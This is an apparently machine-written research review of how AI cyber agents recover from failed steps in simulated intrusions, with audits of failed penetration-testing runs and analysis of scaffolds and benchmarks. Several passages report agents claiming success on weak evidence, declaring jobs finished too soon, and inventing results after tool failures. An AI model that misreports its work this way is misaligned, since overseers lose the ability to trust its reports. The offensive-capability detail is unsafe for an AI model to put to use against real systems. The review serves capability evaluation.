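# Recovery from failed steps by AI cyber agents, 2023 to 2026

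## What recovery from a failed step is, and how it could be measured

An AI cyber agent is a program in which a large language model carries out security work by itself, issuing commands to a computer and using the output of each to choose the next. Researchers and government institutes test these agents on simulated intrusions, partly to learn how much the models could help an attacker. Many of the commands fail, for example because a password is wrong, a service does not respond or a script contains a mistake. A failed step is an action in an intrusion task that does not produce the result the agent needed. Recovery means then reaching the goal of that step, either by repair (correcting the action and trying the same approach again) or by pivot (switching to a different approach).

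Agents became much better at simulated intrusions between 2023 and 2026. It is harder to tell whether they also became better at recovering from failed steps, because most evaluations record little besides how far the agent got. An agent that finishes more tasks may be recovering from failed steps more often, or it may have fewer of them.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The scaffold, the software around it, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and turns the text into actions. The model inside a scaffold is called its backbone model. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop an agent follows in security tasks. The agent executes an action, receives an observation such as the output of a command, updates its record of the run and selects the next action. The simplest agent in the paper has two tools, one for shell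 commands and one for Python scripts. Its memory is a scratchpad inside the prompt, which collects the reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The agent has to summarise the scratchpad when it grows too long for the model to process at once, and if the summary leaves out a dead end, the agent can more easily try it again. A trajectory is the full record of actions, responses and visible reasoning in one run.

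*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmless example of a failed step. In one of the security exercises in the study, which was done with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agent had to open a file whose text encoding it did not know. Suppose the agent writes a short script that opens the file as UTF-8, and Python returns a decoding error. The agent can notice the failure just by reading the response. Diagnosis means working out that the encoding is at fault, rather than a missing file or a lack of permission. The agent can then repair the step by running the script again with another encoding. Even the best models in the study guessed one encoding after another, which wasted tokens. The researchers never saw an agent make the small pivot of running the standard command that identifies a file's encoding directly.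 After a repair, the agent also has to check the text, because some encodings accept any sequence of bytes. A wrong guess can therefore open the file without an error and return nonsense, which the agent will use in later steps if it does not look at the text.

The same study includes a larger pivot. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several times to patch a program with a line-editing tool but kept producing indentation errors and duplicated functions. Eventually it stopped patching and rewrote the whole file from scratch.

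Some of the recovery happens in the scaffold, the software around the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists the handlers that common agent frameworks use for failed tool calls. One from Google retries the call up to three times and adds guidance for reflection. A recovery rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

### Tasks, budgets and types of model

Evaluators use two main kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network where the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human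 would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may process, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Failed steps and repairs both use up this budget. Evaluators may also cap turns, time or spending. Extra budget used to make little difference. In a 2026 post that also draws on tests by the security company Irregular, AISI lists poor recovery from failures among the weaknesses that held earlier models back.

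A time horizon summarizes a model's results as the length of task, in expert human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve in which the chance of success on a task of human length *t* is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is the logistic function, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the horizon at 50 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter threshold of 80 percent and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed under those conditions 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI keeps the budget low because, without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

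The kind of model used as an agent changed over the period. The models of 2023, such as GPT-4, were built for conversation, and evaluators prompted them to act as agents. Reasoning models, which developers train to write extended reasoning before they answer or act, arrived in late 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) says that o1 learned through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails. These behaviors closely match repair and pivot, but this is a developer's description of training, not a measurement of what an agent does after a failed command. From 2025, developers also trained models heavily on agent tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* (April 2025) reports that both models learned through reinforcement learning how and when to use tools. Training a model by reward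 on tasks that it completes through many tool actions is called agentic reinforcement learning.

### Why finishing the task does not reveal recovery

Suppose an intrusion needs *n* steps in a row. Each works at the first attempt with probability *p*, and the agent recovers a failed step with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$P = (p + (1-p)r)^n$$

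For a range of 32 steps this gives:

| Works first time (*p*) | Recovered if it fails (*r*) | Step done in the end | Whole chain succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | about 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.95 | about 19% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | about 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.99 | about 73% |

With the same rate of first-time success, recovery can raise the agent's chance of finishing the range from 3 percent to 73 percent. But the completion rate doesn't distinguish the two agents at 19 percent, one of which never recovers from a failed step. A step stays undone with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so halving the rate of first-time failure has the same effect as halving the share of failures left unrecovered. If an agent finishes the range in three attempts out of ten, an evaluator can infer that it completes each step about 96 percent of the time. That fits *p* = 0.963 with no recovery,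 and it also fits *p* = 0.80 with *r* at about 0.82. Counting completed steps gives a finer score but still doesn't separate first-time success from recovery, since under the formula that count depends on the same combined probability.

Real steps are not independent. One error can make the next more likely, but long chains of work can also succeed more often than independence would predict. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 trajectories, most of them from software engineering and computer use, with step labels checked by human annotators. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40.4 and 58.1 percent. Much of this increase comes from later steps relying on a false belief from an earlier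 one. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed single segments of work 94.9 percent of the time. If segments were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7 percent of the chains. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain did not have to pass every intermediate check again. For these reasons, *r* should not be calculated by putting a range score into the formula, though the formula is useful for showing what the score leaves undetermined.

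*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a slightly richer model that makes the role of recovery clearer. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, an error contaminates a clean run with probability *q*, the agent cleans up a contaminated run with probability *r*, and a contaminated run fails with probability *b*. An error therefore ends in failure with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*). If *b* is 0.05, half of errors end in failure when *r* is 0.05, and a tenth do when *r* is 0.45.

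Time horizons do not get around the difficulty either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of human task time, so that its 50 percent horizon is a half-life. Later fits suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on, and Ord gave up the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this decline does not establish that agents recover, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. The agent fails the hard tasks early, and the average risk falls because mostly easy ones are left. The curve can look the same even if the risk rises within every task, as one would expect if uncorrected errors piled up. Zhao also asked two open models for twice as many steps on the same problem,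 and accuracy on the shared first steps dropped in all four experiments, which means that a step's *p* depends partly on the length of the task.

### The selection problem

Counting recoveries directly can mislead when the models differ in strength, because a better model fails only on harder steps. Suppose an old model fails ten steps of a task, six easy and four hard, and recovers from three of the easy failures, a rate of 30 percent. A new model fails only the four hard steps and recovers from one, a rate of 25 percent. The new model has a lower recovery rate, even though it failed none of the easy steps and recovered from one hard failure, while the old model recovered from no hard failures.

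Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a similar pattern in school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's chat model, which got 94 percent of the problems right, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17 percent) when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5, which got 66 percent right, corrected 45 of 168 (27 percent). Li attributes the difference to the stronger model's remaining errors being deeper. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 percent of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors were faults of logic or came from misreading the problem or setting it up wrongly. Thirty errors is a small sample, the confidence intervals overlap, and the models themselves classified the errors. Still, the reasoning that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to correct is sound, and the same effect distorts counts of why runs fail. Kwa and colleagues give this warning about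 their own comparison of failed runs by GPT-4 and o1, because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

An evaluator can compare models on the same failures by counting only the steps that both models failed, starting both from a saved point just after a failure, or deliberately causing the same failure in both.

### What a study could measure directly

Four measures reflect recovery more directly than the final outcome does: the share of failed steps that the agent later completes, how often it repeats an action unchanged, how long it takes to switch to a different approach, and how it responds to a planted fault.

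The share of failed steps later completed is the closest measure of *r*, but its value depends heavily on what the denominator counts. *ReflectPO* (2026) distinguishes the share of erroneous steps that the agent later recovers from the share of error-containing runs in which it corrects every error. These were about 19 and 14 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on everyday tool-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a first mistake and still solves the task, and they find a recovery rate of 30.5 percent. They also define a mistake more narrowly than a failed step: it must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. In an intrusion, a sensible probe that finds nothing is a failed step but not a mistake, so researchers studying intrusions would need to specify which they were counting.

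A measured recovery rate also depends on who or what judges the runs. *ReflectPO* used a language model as judge. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8 percent of software runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. This is a reason to have humans check any automated recovery rate.

Recovery also depends on the environment. In the same data, software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error traces exposed the mistakes. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. A benchmark's rules can also rule out recovery. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from between 3.3 and 25.9 percent of malformed tool calls,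 depending on the model, but never from an episode in which the model repeated a single token to its output limit, because the benchmark ends the run at that point.

Repetition is easier to count, and a program can do it from the logs, but it needs a careful definition. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the fault. They made three or more calls with the same arguments in under 2 percent. The other repeated calls were attempts at repair, good or bad. Retrying once without changes may also be the right response to a timeout.

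The time an agent takes to pivot after a failed step, measured in actions or tokens, is meaningful only alongside a judgement of whether the abandoned approach could have worked. Pivoting too late spends the budget on a dead end, but an agent can also pivot too early and abandon an approach that one correction would have fixed. Pivoting quickly does not guarantee recovery either. Bouchari and colleagues describe single-agent runs in which the agent lost focus and moved through plausible but irrelevant approaches, and these failed runs were among their longest.

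A planted fault deals with the selection problem because every model meets the same failure. The most careful example of this design is Kraishan's study, which ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking and similar settings. In each of the 1,920 trials, a layer between the agent and its tools introduced one fault at a chosen point. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8 percent when nothing was wrong. Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state with the one the same model reached in a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3 percent of the time. Against that baseline, only removing a tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9 percent. Recovery from the other three faults was around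 60 percent, so without the baseline they would have looked harmful too.

Checking the final state matters because an agent's own report is poor evidence. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes invent a result after a tool fails, even when they are shown the error message. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore inspects the files and issues that an agent leaves in a test installation of GitLab, a code-hosting platform. A CTF offers some protection because an invented flag does not score, but this checks only the last step.

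Planted faults are a limited test because they come from outside the agent. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error more readily when it appears in someone else's text than in their own. An agent that copes well with a broken tool may still do badly with its own wrong assumption about the network, which is probably the more common problem in an intrusion.

### Three candidate causes

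If recovery has improved, the three main possible causes are extended reasoning, agentic reinforcement learning and security knowledge. Extended reasoning lets the model compare the response with what it expected and consider several explanations before it acts again. Agentic reinforcement learning could give the model practice at recovering, because commands fail constantly in training runs and the runs that get past the failures are rewarded. Security knowledge may make recovery faster. A model that recognises what a particular refusal from a server usually means can diagnose the failure immediately, and it knows more alternative approaches to try. All three should also raise first-time success, so evidence that one of them helps agents finish intrusions doesn't show that it helps them recover.

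Comparing a model with its successor cannot show which change affected recovery, because developers change several things at once. OpenAI says o3 used ten times more training compute in reinforcement learning and more reasoning at the time of use, and it introduced training in tool use in the same release. New models also usually have newer training data with more security material.

Evaluators also change the scaffold around the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that better reasoning and better scaffolds probably reinforce each other, and AISI raised one model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks by improving only the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues ran GPT-4 in a scaffold that takes one proposed command at a time, but ran o1 in one that collects six proposals, three of them made without regard to the current plan, and executes the one rated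 best. The scaffold used for o1 makes blind repetition less likely with any model.

Cleaner comparisons change one thing at a time. An experimenter can run the same model with more or less reasoning, or give an agent the security fact it lacks and see whether it then succeeds. A developer can train one copy of a model on agent tasks but not another. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because training on agent tasks may also teach a model to reason longer.

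## Audits of failed runs, model against model

Completion rates don't show whether an agent recovered from its failed steps or just had fewer of them. The most direct evidence comes from people who read trajectories and label what went wrong. They can see whether the agent noticed an error, corrected the right thing, or went back to an approach that had already failed. This work is slow, so there are only a handful of these audits, and most cover models that have since been replaced. The audits also concentrate on failed runs, so they usually don't count recoveries in runs that went on to succeed. Readers can use them to learn how recovery fails, but can't calculate a recovery rate from them.

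### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this work a language model could do. They chose 13 practice machines from two training platforms, HackTheBox and VulnHub, and divided the attacks on them into 182 sub-tasks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard. None of them could run commands in this set-up, so certified penetration testers entered whatever the model proposed and sent back the output. The testers were not allowed to correct even obvious mistakes or add comments. They continued until the model found a solution or reached a deadlock.

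These models already had much of what they needed to repair a failed step. They used security tools well, interpreted the output and proposed sensible next actions. They had more trouble pivoting to a different line of attack. As a conversation grew, they lost track of earlier discoveries and gave too much weight to the most recent task, whether or not it had revealed a vulnerability. As a result, they neglected openings that earlier steps had exposed and failed to complete the attack on the machine.

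The researchers responded with a scaffold, also called PentestGPT. It keeps a tree of finished and open tasks and has separate modules for choosing strategy, writing commands and condensing output. It completed 58.6 percent more sub-tasks than GPT-4 did when used directly, which suggests that part of the weakness was in keeping track of tasks. PentestGPT has since become a standard point of comparison, and all but one of the studies below include it.

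### GPT-4.1 against GPT-5.1

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, come closest to a fair comparison of an older and a newer model, because they ran both in the same scaffolds. Each of their 20 tasks used a server with a publicly documented vulnerability. The vulnerabilities dated from 2014 to 2023 and were mostly in web software. The agent received the vulnerability's identifier and a description of the evidence to bring back, such as the contents of a certain file. The tasks therefore tested whether the agent could exploit a vulnerability it had been told about on a particular machine.

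In the first scaffold, PentestGPT, a person again executed the commands. PentestAgent works by itself through a command shell. EnIGMA, designed for CTFs, also works by itself and has interactive tools. The researchers ran each scaffold three times per task with each of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and checked all 360 trajectories by hand. The agents reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. In the other 63, the agent had accepted evidence that proved nothing, guessed the answer, or reached it by a route unrelated to the vulnerability.

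| Scaffold | Model | Valid successes in 60 runs | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | Average progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PentestGPT | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 15% | 0.42 |
| PentestGPT | GPT-5.1 | 15 | 35% | 0.57 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-4.1 | 6 | 25% | 0.47 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-5.1 | 19 | 50% | 0.60 |
| EnIGMA | GPT-4.1 | 13 | 45% | 0.44 |
| EnIGMA | GPT-5.1 | 12 | 45% | 0.43 |

Progress is the share of a task's necessary intermediate states that a run reached. The newer model roughly tripled the successes of two scaffolds but did not improve the third's results.

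Two of the authors then labelled the 291 failed runs with nine causes. A run could have several causes, but each counted only once per run, however often it occurred. The paper gives the shares for each scaffold. Adding them up by model gives the following:

| Cause | GPT-4.1 (157 failed runs) | GPT-5.1 (134 failed runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could not build a working exploit | 80% | 81% |
| Repeated a failed action, assumption or strategy within the run | 70% | 63% |
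| Assumed software or files that were not there | 59% | 53% |
| Drifted away from the relevant path | 57% | 55% |
| Treated weak evidence as success | 52% | 47% |
| Tied the vulnerability to the wrong part of the target | 46% | 39% |
| Misused a tool | 39% | 41% |
| Returned to a path that had failed in an earlier run | 36% | 36% |
| Got partway in but could not bring back the evidence | 7% | 9% |

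The most common cause of failure was difficulty in building an exploit, the code or request that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and its share of failed runs did not shrink. The shares for repetition within a run, false verification, and mistakes about the target or its software each fell by five to seven percentage points, while the share for drift hardly changed.

These figures are shares of failed runs, and the tasks GPT-5.1 failed were probably harder, so the selection problem applies here too. Comparing counts instead of shares helps a little. From the older model to the newer, failed runs fell by 15 percent. Failed runs with repetition fell by 24 percent, from 110 to 84, those with false verification by 23 percent, and those with drift by 17 percent. Repetition and false verification therefore declined somewhat faster than failure in general, but drift did not clearly do so.

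The row about earlier runs has little to do with recovery. The three runs of a task were independent, so an agent that tried the same failed approach in the second and third runs was not necessarily ignoring a lesson.

The pooled figures also hide large differences between the scaffolds, especially for the three causes closest to recovery:

| Cause | PentestGPT | PentestAgent | EnIGMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
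| Repetition, GPT-4.1 | 29 of 56 | 41 of 54 | 40 of 47 |
| Repetition, GPT-5.1 | 37 of 45 | 16 of 41 | 31 of 48 |
| Drift, GPT-4.1 | 28 of 56 | 18 of 54 | 43 of 47 |
| Drift, GPT-5.1 | 23 of 45 | 9 of 41 | 42 of 48 |
| False verification, GPT-4.1 | 18 of 56 | 26 of 54 | 38 of 47 |
| False verification, GPT-5.1 | 3 of 45 | 17 of 41 | 43 of 48 |

#### Repetition

In one EnIGMA run, GPT-4.1 repeated a script edit later in the run after receiving a message that the changes had not gone through and an instruction not to try the same edit again. With GPT-5.1, the share of failed runs with repetition fell by half in PentestAgent, fell less in EnIGMA, and rose sharply in PentestGPT.

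EnIGMA offers the cleanest comparison because the two models failed almost the same number of runs with it. Nine fewer failed runs contained repetition with GPT-5.1 than with the other model, but the agent did not solve more tasks or make more progress. Yu and colleagues observe that once EnIGMA commits to the wrong part of a target, its repair loop can keep refining an unproductive branch. An agent that varies an unproductive attack may therefore repeat itself less without recovering more often.

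The rise in PentestGPT is harder to explain, and the paper gives no reason for it. Longer runs may be the cause. A PentestGPT run ends when the agent reports that it has finished, and GPT-5.1 made far fewer false claims of success. Some runs that would have stopped early with GPT-4.1 may have continued with GPT-5.1 long enough to include a repeated mistake. The greater average progress fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

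#### Drift

A run drifts when the agent leaves the relevant path and spends its effort on something of little value. After repeated connection timeouts on one task, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA pivoted to checking the network and guessing at protocols, and never returned to the attack.

Three-quarters of the runs with drift also contained repetition, compared with 56 percent of the runs without drift. Yu and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that agents repeat failed actions once they have left the productive path, but repetition was also common without drift, which weakens the link.

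GPT-5.1 drifted less often than the other model in PentestAgent, but about as often in the other two scaffolds. In EnIGMA, nearly nine in ten failed runs showed drift with either model. PentestAgent, the simplest of the three scaffolds, had the least drift with both.

#### False verification

An agent that wrongly treats a failed step as successful will not try to recover from it. PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 once received a server error, treated it as evidence that its command had run, and continued as if it controlled the machine. Such mistakes became rare in PentestGPT with the newer model, occurring in 7 percent of failed runs, but the same model made them in 90 percent of failed runs in EnIGMA. A person ran PentestGPT's commands, which may have helped, although the person did nothing else except return the output. GPT-5.1 therefore did not check its results equally well in both agents.

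#### Failures of diagnosis

The researchers also recorded where each failed run got stuck. In 39 percent, the agent stalled while confirming which part of the server was open to attack, and in 35 percent while triggering the vulnerability. Only 6 percent stalled while finding the target and 4 percent while verifying the result. When an early mistake caused later ones, the coders recorded the early one. For example, if an agent chose the wrong address on the server and then sent a series of failing requests, they recorded the choice of address.

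Many of the unsuccessful repairs were therefore probably aimed at the wrong fault. The agent changed the request when it should have checked whether it was sending it to the right place. In one run, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA misidentified the vulnerable product and probed for a different program, so no correction to its requests could have helped.

### Does the harder kind of failure depend on the model?

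In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues argue that some failures will persist even as models improve. The two lead authors had also led the PentestGPT study. The team read 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five scaffolds, and divided the failures into two types.

In a capability gap, the agent reasons correctly but can't carry out its plan, perhaps because it lacks a tool or gets the syntax wrong. Capability gaps made up 42 percent of failures. Missing tools and wrong syntax accounted for 26 percentage points, and misread output and gaps in knowledge for the other 16. In terms of recovery, a capability gap is mostly a failure to repair. To check that help reduces such failures, the researchers gave an agent better tool documentation. A later section covers this test with the experiments on security knowledge.

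In a complexity barrier, the agent has the tools and knowledge, as earlier steps in the same run show, but loses its way. These made up 58 percent:

- In 18 percent of the runs, the agent forgot something it had found, such as a password, by the time it needed it.
- In 16 percent, it committed to one line of attack too early and missed an easier one.
- In 12 percent, it kept gathering information and never acted on it.
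- In 12 percent, it completed separate stages but could not connect them.

Early commitment is the clearest failure to pivot. Forgetting causes new failed steps and also removes the alternatives an agent might pivot to.

The balance between capability gaps and complexity barriers depended on the length of the task. On XBOW, a set of 104 web tasks that usually take one to three steps, 68 percent of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, a practice Windows network with five hosts where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79 percent were complexity barriers. Deng and colleagues conclude that the barriers share one root cause, agents' inability to judge the difficulty of a task as they work. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30 has no basis for giving it up. They describe this inability as largely independent of the model.

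#### The comparison that is missing

The paper does not test that independence directly. The researchers ran every scaffold with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but they sampled the 200 runs by scaffold and benchmark and give no breakdown by model. A reader can't tell whether GPT-5 forgot passwords less often than GPT-4o or pivoted sooner.

The completion rates are an indirect test. The same paper includes a second round with three later models, and four scaffolds appear in both rounds. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among those four scaffolds, with extended reasoning switched off for the later models.

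| Model | XBOW tasks completed | Machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD hosts taken over, of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 4–6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35–44% | 6 | 0–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37–46% | 6–7 | 0–1 |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 7–8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38–46% | 5–7 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–54% | 6–8 | 0–2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43–52% | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The 13 machines come from the PentestGPT study. A fifth scaffold, Cochise, is specialised for Windows networks. It took over one GOAD host with GPT-4o and two with each of the other first-round models. Extended reasoning raised most scores modestly.

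On GOAD, where complexity barriers dominate, all four scaffolds went from no hosts with GPT-4o to one with GPT-5. This suggests that the barriers are not strictly independent of the model, although the change is only one host. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was even smaller, so if better models were removing the barriers, they were doing so slowly.

The scaffold made a larger difference. The researchers built a new scaffold, PentestGPT v2, which scores the difficulty of each line of attack. The score combines the estimated number of steps left, the strength of the evidence so far, the share of the model's context already in use and the success rate on that line of attack. If the score stays high after several attempts, the scaffold drops that line of attack. With the same three later models and no extended reasoning, PentestGPT v2 compromised three hosts on GOAD. In a separate test, adding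 difficulty assessment to agents cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58 to 27 percent and left capability gaps unchanged.

This is good evidence that the older scaffolds lacked something useful, but not that a model could never supply the same judgement by itself. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that future models may resolve challenges they currently class as hard. In Yu and colleagues' later audit, the share of failed runs with drift barely changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which supports the view that the problem persists. But in PentestAgent the share fell by a third, which suggests that a better model can help when the scaffold allows it. The claim is reasonable for models up to late 2025 in scaffolds of this kind. Long attacks by newer models, which the next section covers, test it harder than anything in the paper.

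#### Pivots, counted

The same study is one of the few to measure pivoting directly. On the 13 machines, the original PentestGPT took an average of 12.4 steps down a path before pivoting, and PentestGPT v2 took 5.1. The original made 0.4 successful pivots per machine, compared with 2.6 for v2, and explored fewer than half as many branches.

On one difficult machine, the original scaffold obtained encrypted passwords and tried to crack them. After 47 failed attempts, the record of the run had grown so long that the model never went back to look at the passwords, whose unusual format offered another way past the login. PentestGPT v2 also started by cracking, but the repeated failures raised the difficulty score, and the agent looked for alternatives and found the other way in.

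The new version had the opposite problem on the one machine it could not take over, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service correctly, failed three times to find a fault in it, and dropped the only approach that could have worked. The score can't show whether an approach is hopeless or just unfamiliar.

Deng and colleagues measured this trade-off while tuning the scaffold on 30 runs with GPT-4o. When set to give up soonest, the agent wrongly abandoned 8.4 percent of branches and wasted 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones. When set to persist longest, it wrongly abandoned 1.2 percent and wasted 6.9 attempts. The best-performing setting was in between, at 2.8 percent and 4.1 attempts. Completion ranged only from 71 to 74 percent of sub-tasks, so the timing of pivots mattered less here than one might expect from the contrast between the two versions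 of PentestGPT.

### Loops and early stops

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) found that getting stuck in a loop, often described as a weakness of language models, was a property of one scaffold, AutoAttacker. The study compared GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as plain agents with three scaffolds that run on GPT-4: PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal. The tasks ranged from reconnaissance to attacks on Windows directory services, and human testers could step in. AutoAttacker got stuck in a loop in 50 percent of cases, while the other five systems, including plain GPT-4, did so in none.

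The researchers traced 68 percent of looping and repetition to instructions that gave no condition for stopping. Another 22 percent came from modules that did not share information, and only 10 percent from the model's tendency to repeat safe steps. If they are right, an evaluator who saw only AutoAttacker would have blamed GPT-4 for a fault in the program around it.

Among the three plain agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed the fewest sub-tasks, averaging 36 percent, compared with 65 percent for Claude and 73 percent for GPT-4. It also misinterpreted tools more often, in 20 percent of cases compared with 5 and 8 percent for the other two. Each model did not at first use the right strategy for a credential attack in at least half of cases, and none completed a task that required reacting to live network traffic. The paper also describes syntax errors that persisted after an agent received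 corrective feedback.

Huang and colleagues then added five components to the scaffolds, one at a time. Adaptive planning, which lets the agent revise its plan after a partial failure, produced the largest gain of the five in completion rate in both AutoAttacker (27 percentage points) and PenHeal (20 points). The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting rates in this test are 20 to 27 points lower than the averages of the completion rates the paper gives elsewhere for the same scaffolds.

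Agents also fail to recover when they give up too soon, and this failure varies more clearly by model. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same server, which had three poorly secured services. Each run had at most 25 turns.

| Outcome in 100 runs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | qwen2.5-coder:14b |
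| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke into all three services | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Declared the job finished too soon | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Quit within three turns | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Ran out of turns | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| Cut short by a service outage | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest model, qwen2.5-coder:14b, declared the job finished too soon in 52 runs. In 51 of these it had broken into one or two of the three services, usually two. In another 20 runs it gave up almost immediately. GPT-4o-mini kept going for much longer and more often ran out of turns. Claude's figures look mediocre only because an outage at its developer, Anthropic, cut some runs short. Every other Claude run ended with all three services compromised.

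The server also did not respond to the usual check for whether a machine is online, so every model had to deal with the possibility that an ordinary scan would show nothing there. Gemini accepted that result and gave up in eight runs, although a different scan setting would have found the server. It succeeded completely in most of its other runs. An evaluation with a single run per task would not show that the same model, given the same instructions, recovered from this failed step in some runs and not in others.

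Erdem also reports a self-correction rate, which counts any new command after a timeout or a blocked command as a correction, whether or not the new command works. Gemini scores 1.0, GPT-4o-mini 0.97, qwen 0.92 and Claude 0.61, though Claude's low figure partly reflects the outage. The rate doesn't include failures that look like ordinary output, so Gemini has a perfect score even though it abandoned eight runs after a misleading scan.

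None of the 400 runs ended in a loop, again in large part because of the scaffold. When three responses in a row began with the same text, the scaffold instructed the model to stop repeating itself and move on. It gave a similar instruction when the agent stayed too long in one phase of the attack. These instructions can make a model look better at changing approach than it is.

### Scoring repair as a task of its own

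All of these studies examine whatever failures occur during a model's runs, so each model faces its own set. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting an attack into stages and testing models on each stage separately. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 vulnerable web environments, with reference answers from security experts.

In one stage, exploit revision, the model receives an exploit *e* and the response *r* from running it, and has to produce a corrected exploit *ê*. This is almost exactly what this report means by repair, and the benchmark evaluates it separately for all nine models, which range from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. Under this definition, a test could give every model the same failed exploit, which would avoid the selection problem. However, the stage doesn't test whether the model can notice by itself that something went wrong,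 which is the first part of recovery.

Another stage, attack decision-making, tests something close to a pivot. The model receives the remaining weaknesses, along with the weakness the agent tried last and the target's response, and chooses which to attack next. The last attempt may have succeeded or failed, so the stage doesn't measure only pivots.

The models did poorly across the stages, including revision. They were especially weak at making decisions and writing the first exploit, with average scores of around 0.25. At that level, most first exploits are wrong, so an agent would depend heavily on revising them. In full attacks, PentestGPT succeeded 39 percent of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31 percent of the time when a program did. Two fully autonomous scaffolds succeeded 3 and 6 percent of the time.

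### Limits of the audits

GPT-5.1 is the newest model whose failed runs researchers coded by hand in these studies. Several of the others were small or cheap models even at the time of testing. The results therefore describe the middle of the 2023 to 2026 period much better than its end, and models that can finish long attacks may fail in ways that none of these categories cover.

The samples are also smaller than they look. Yu and colleagues coded 291 failed runs, but these come from only 20 tasks, and an agent that shows a failure pattern in one attempt at a task is likely to show it in all three. The nine-run drop in EnIGMA's repetition could come from as few as three tasks. Deng and colleagues' 200 runs cover five scaffolds, three benchmarks and four models, so an even split would leave only ten runs per scaffold-model pair.

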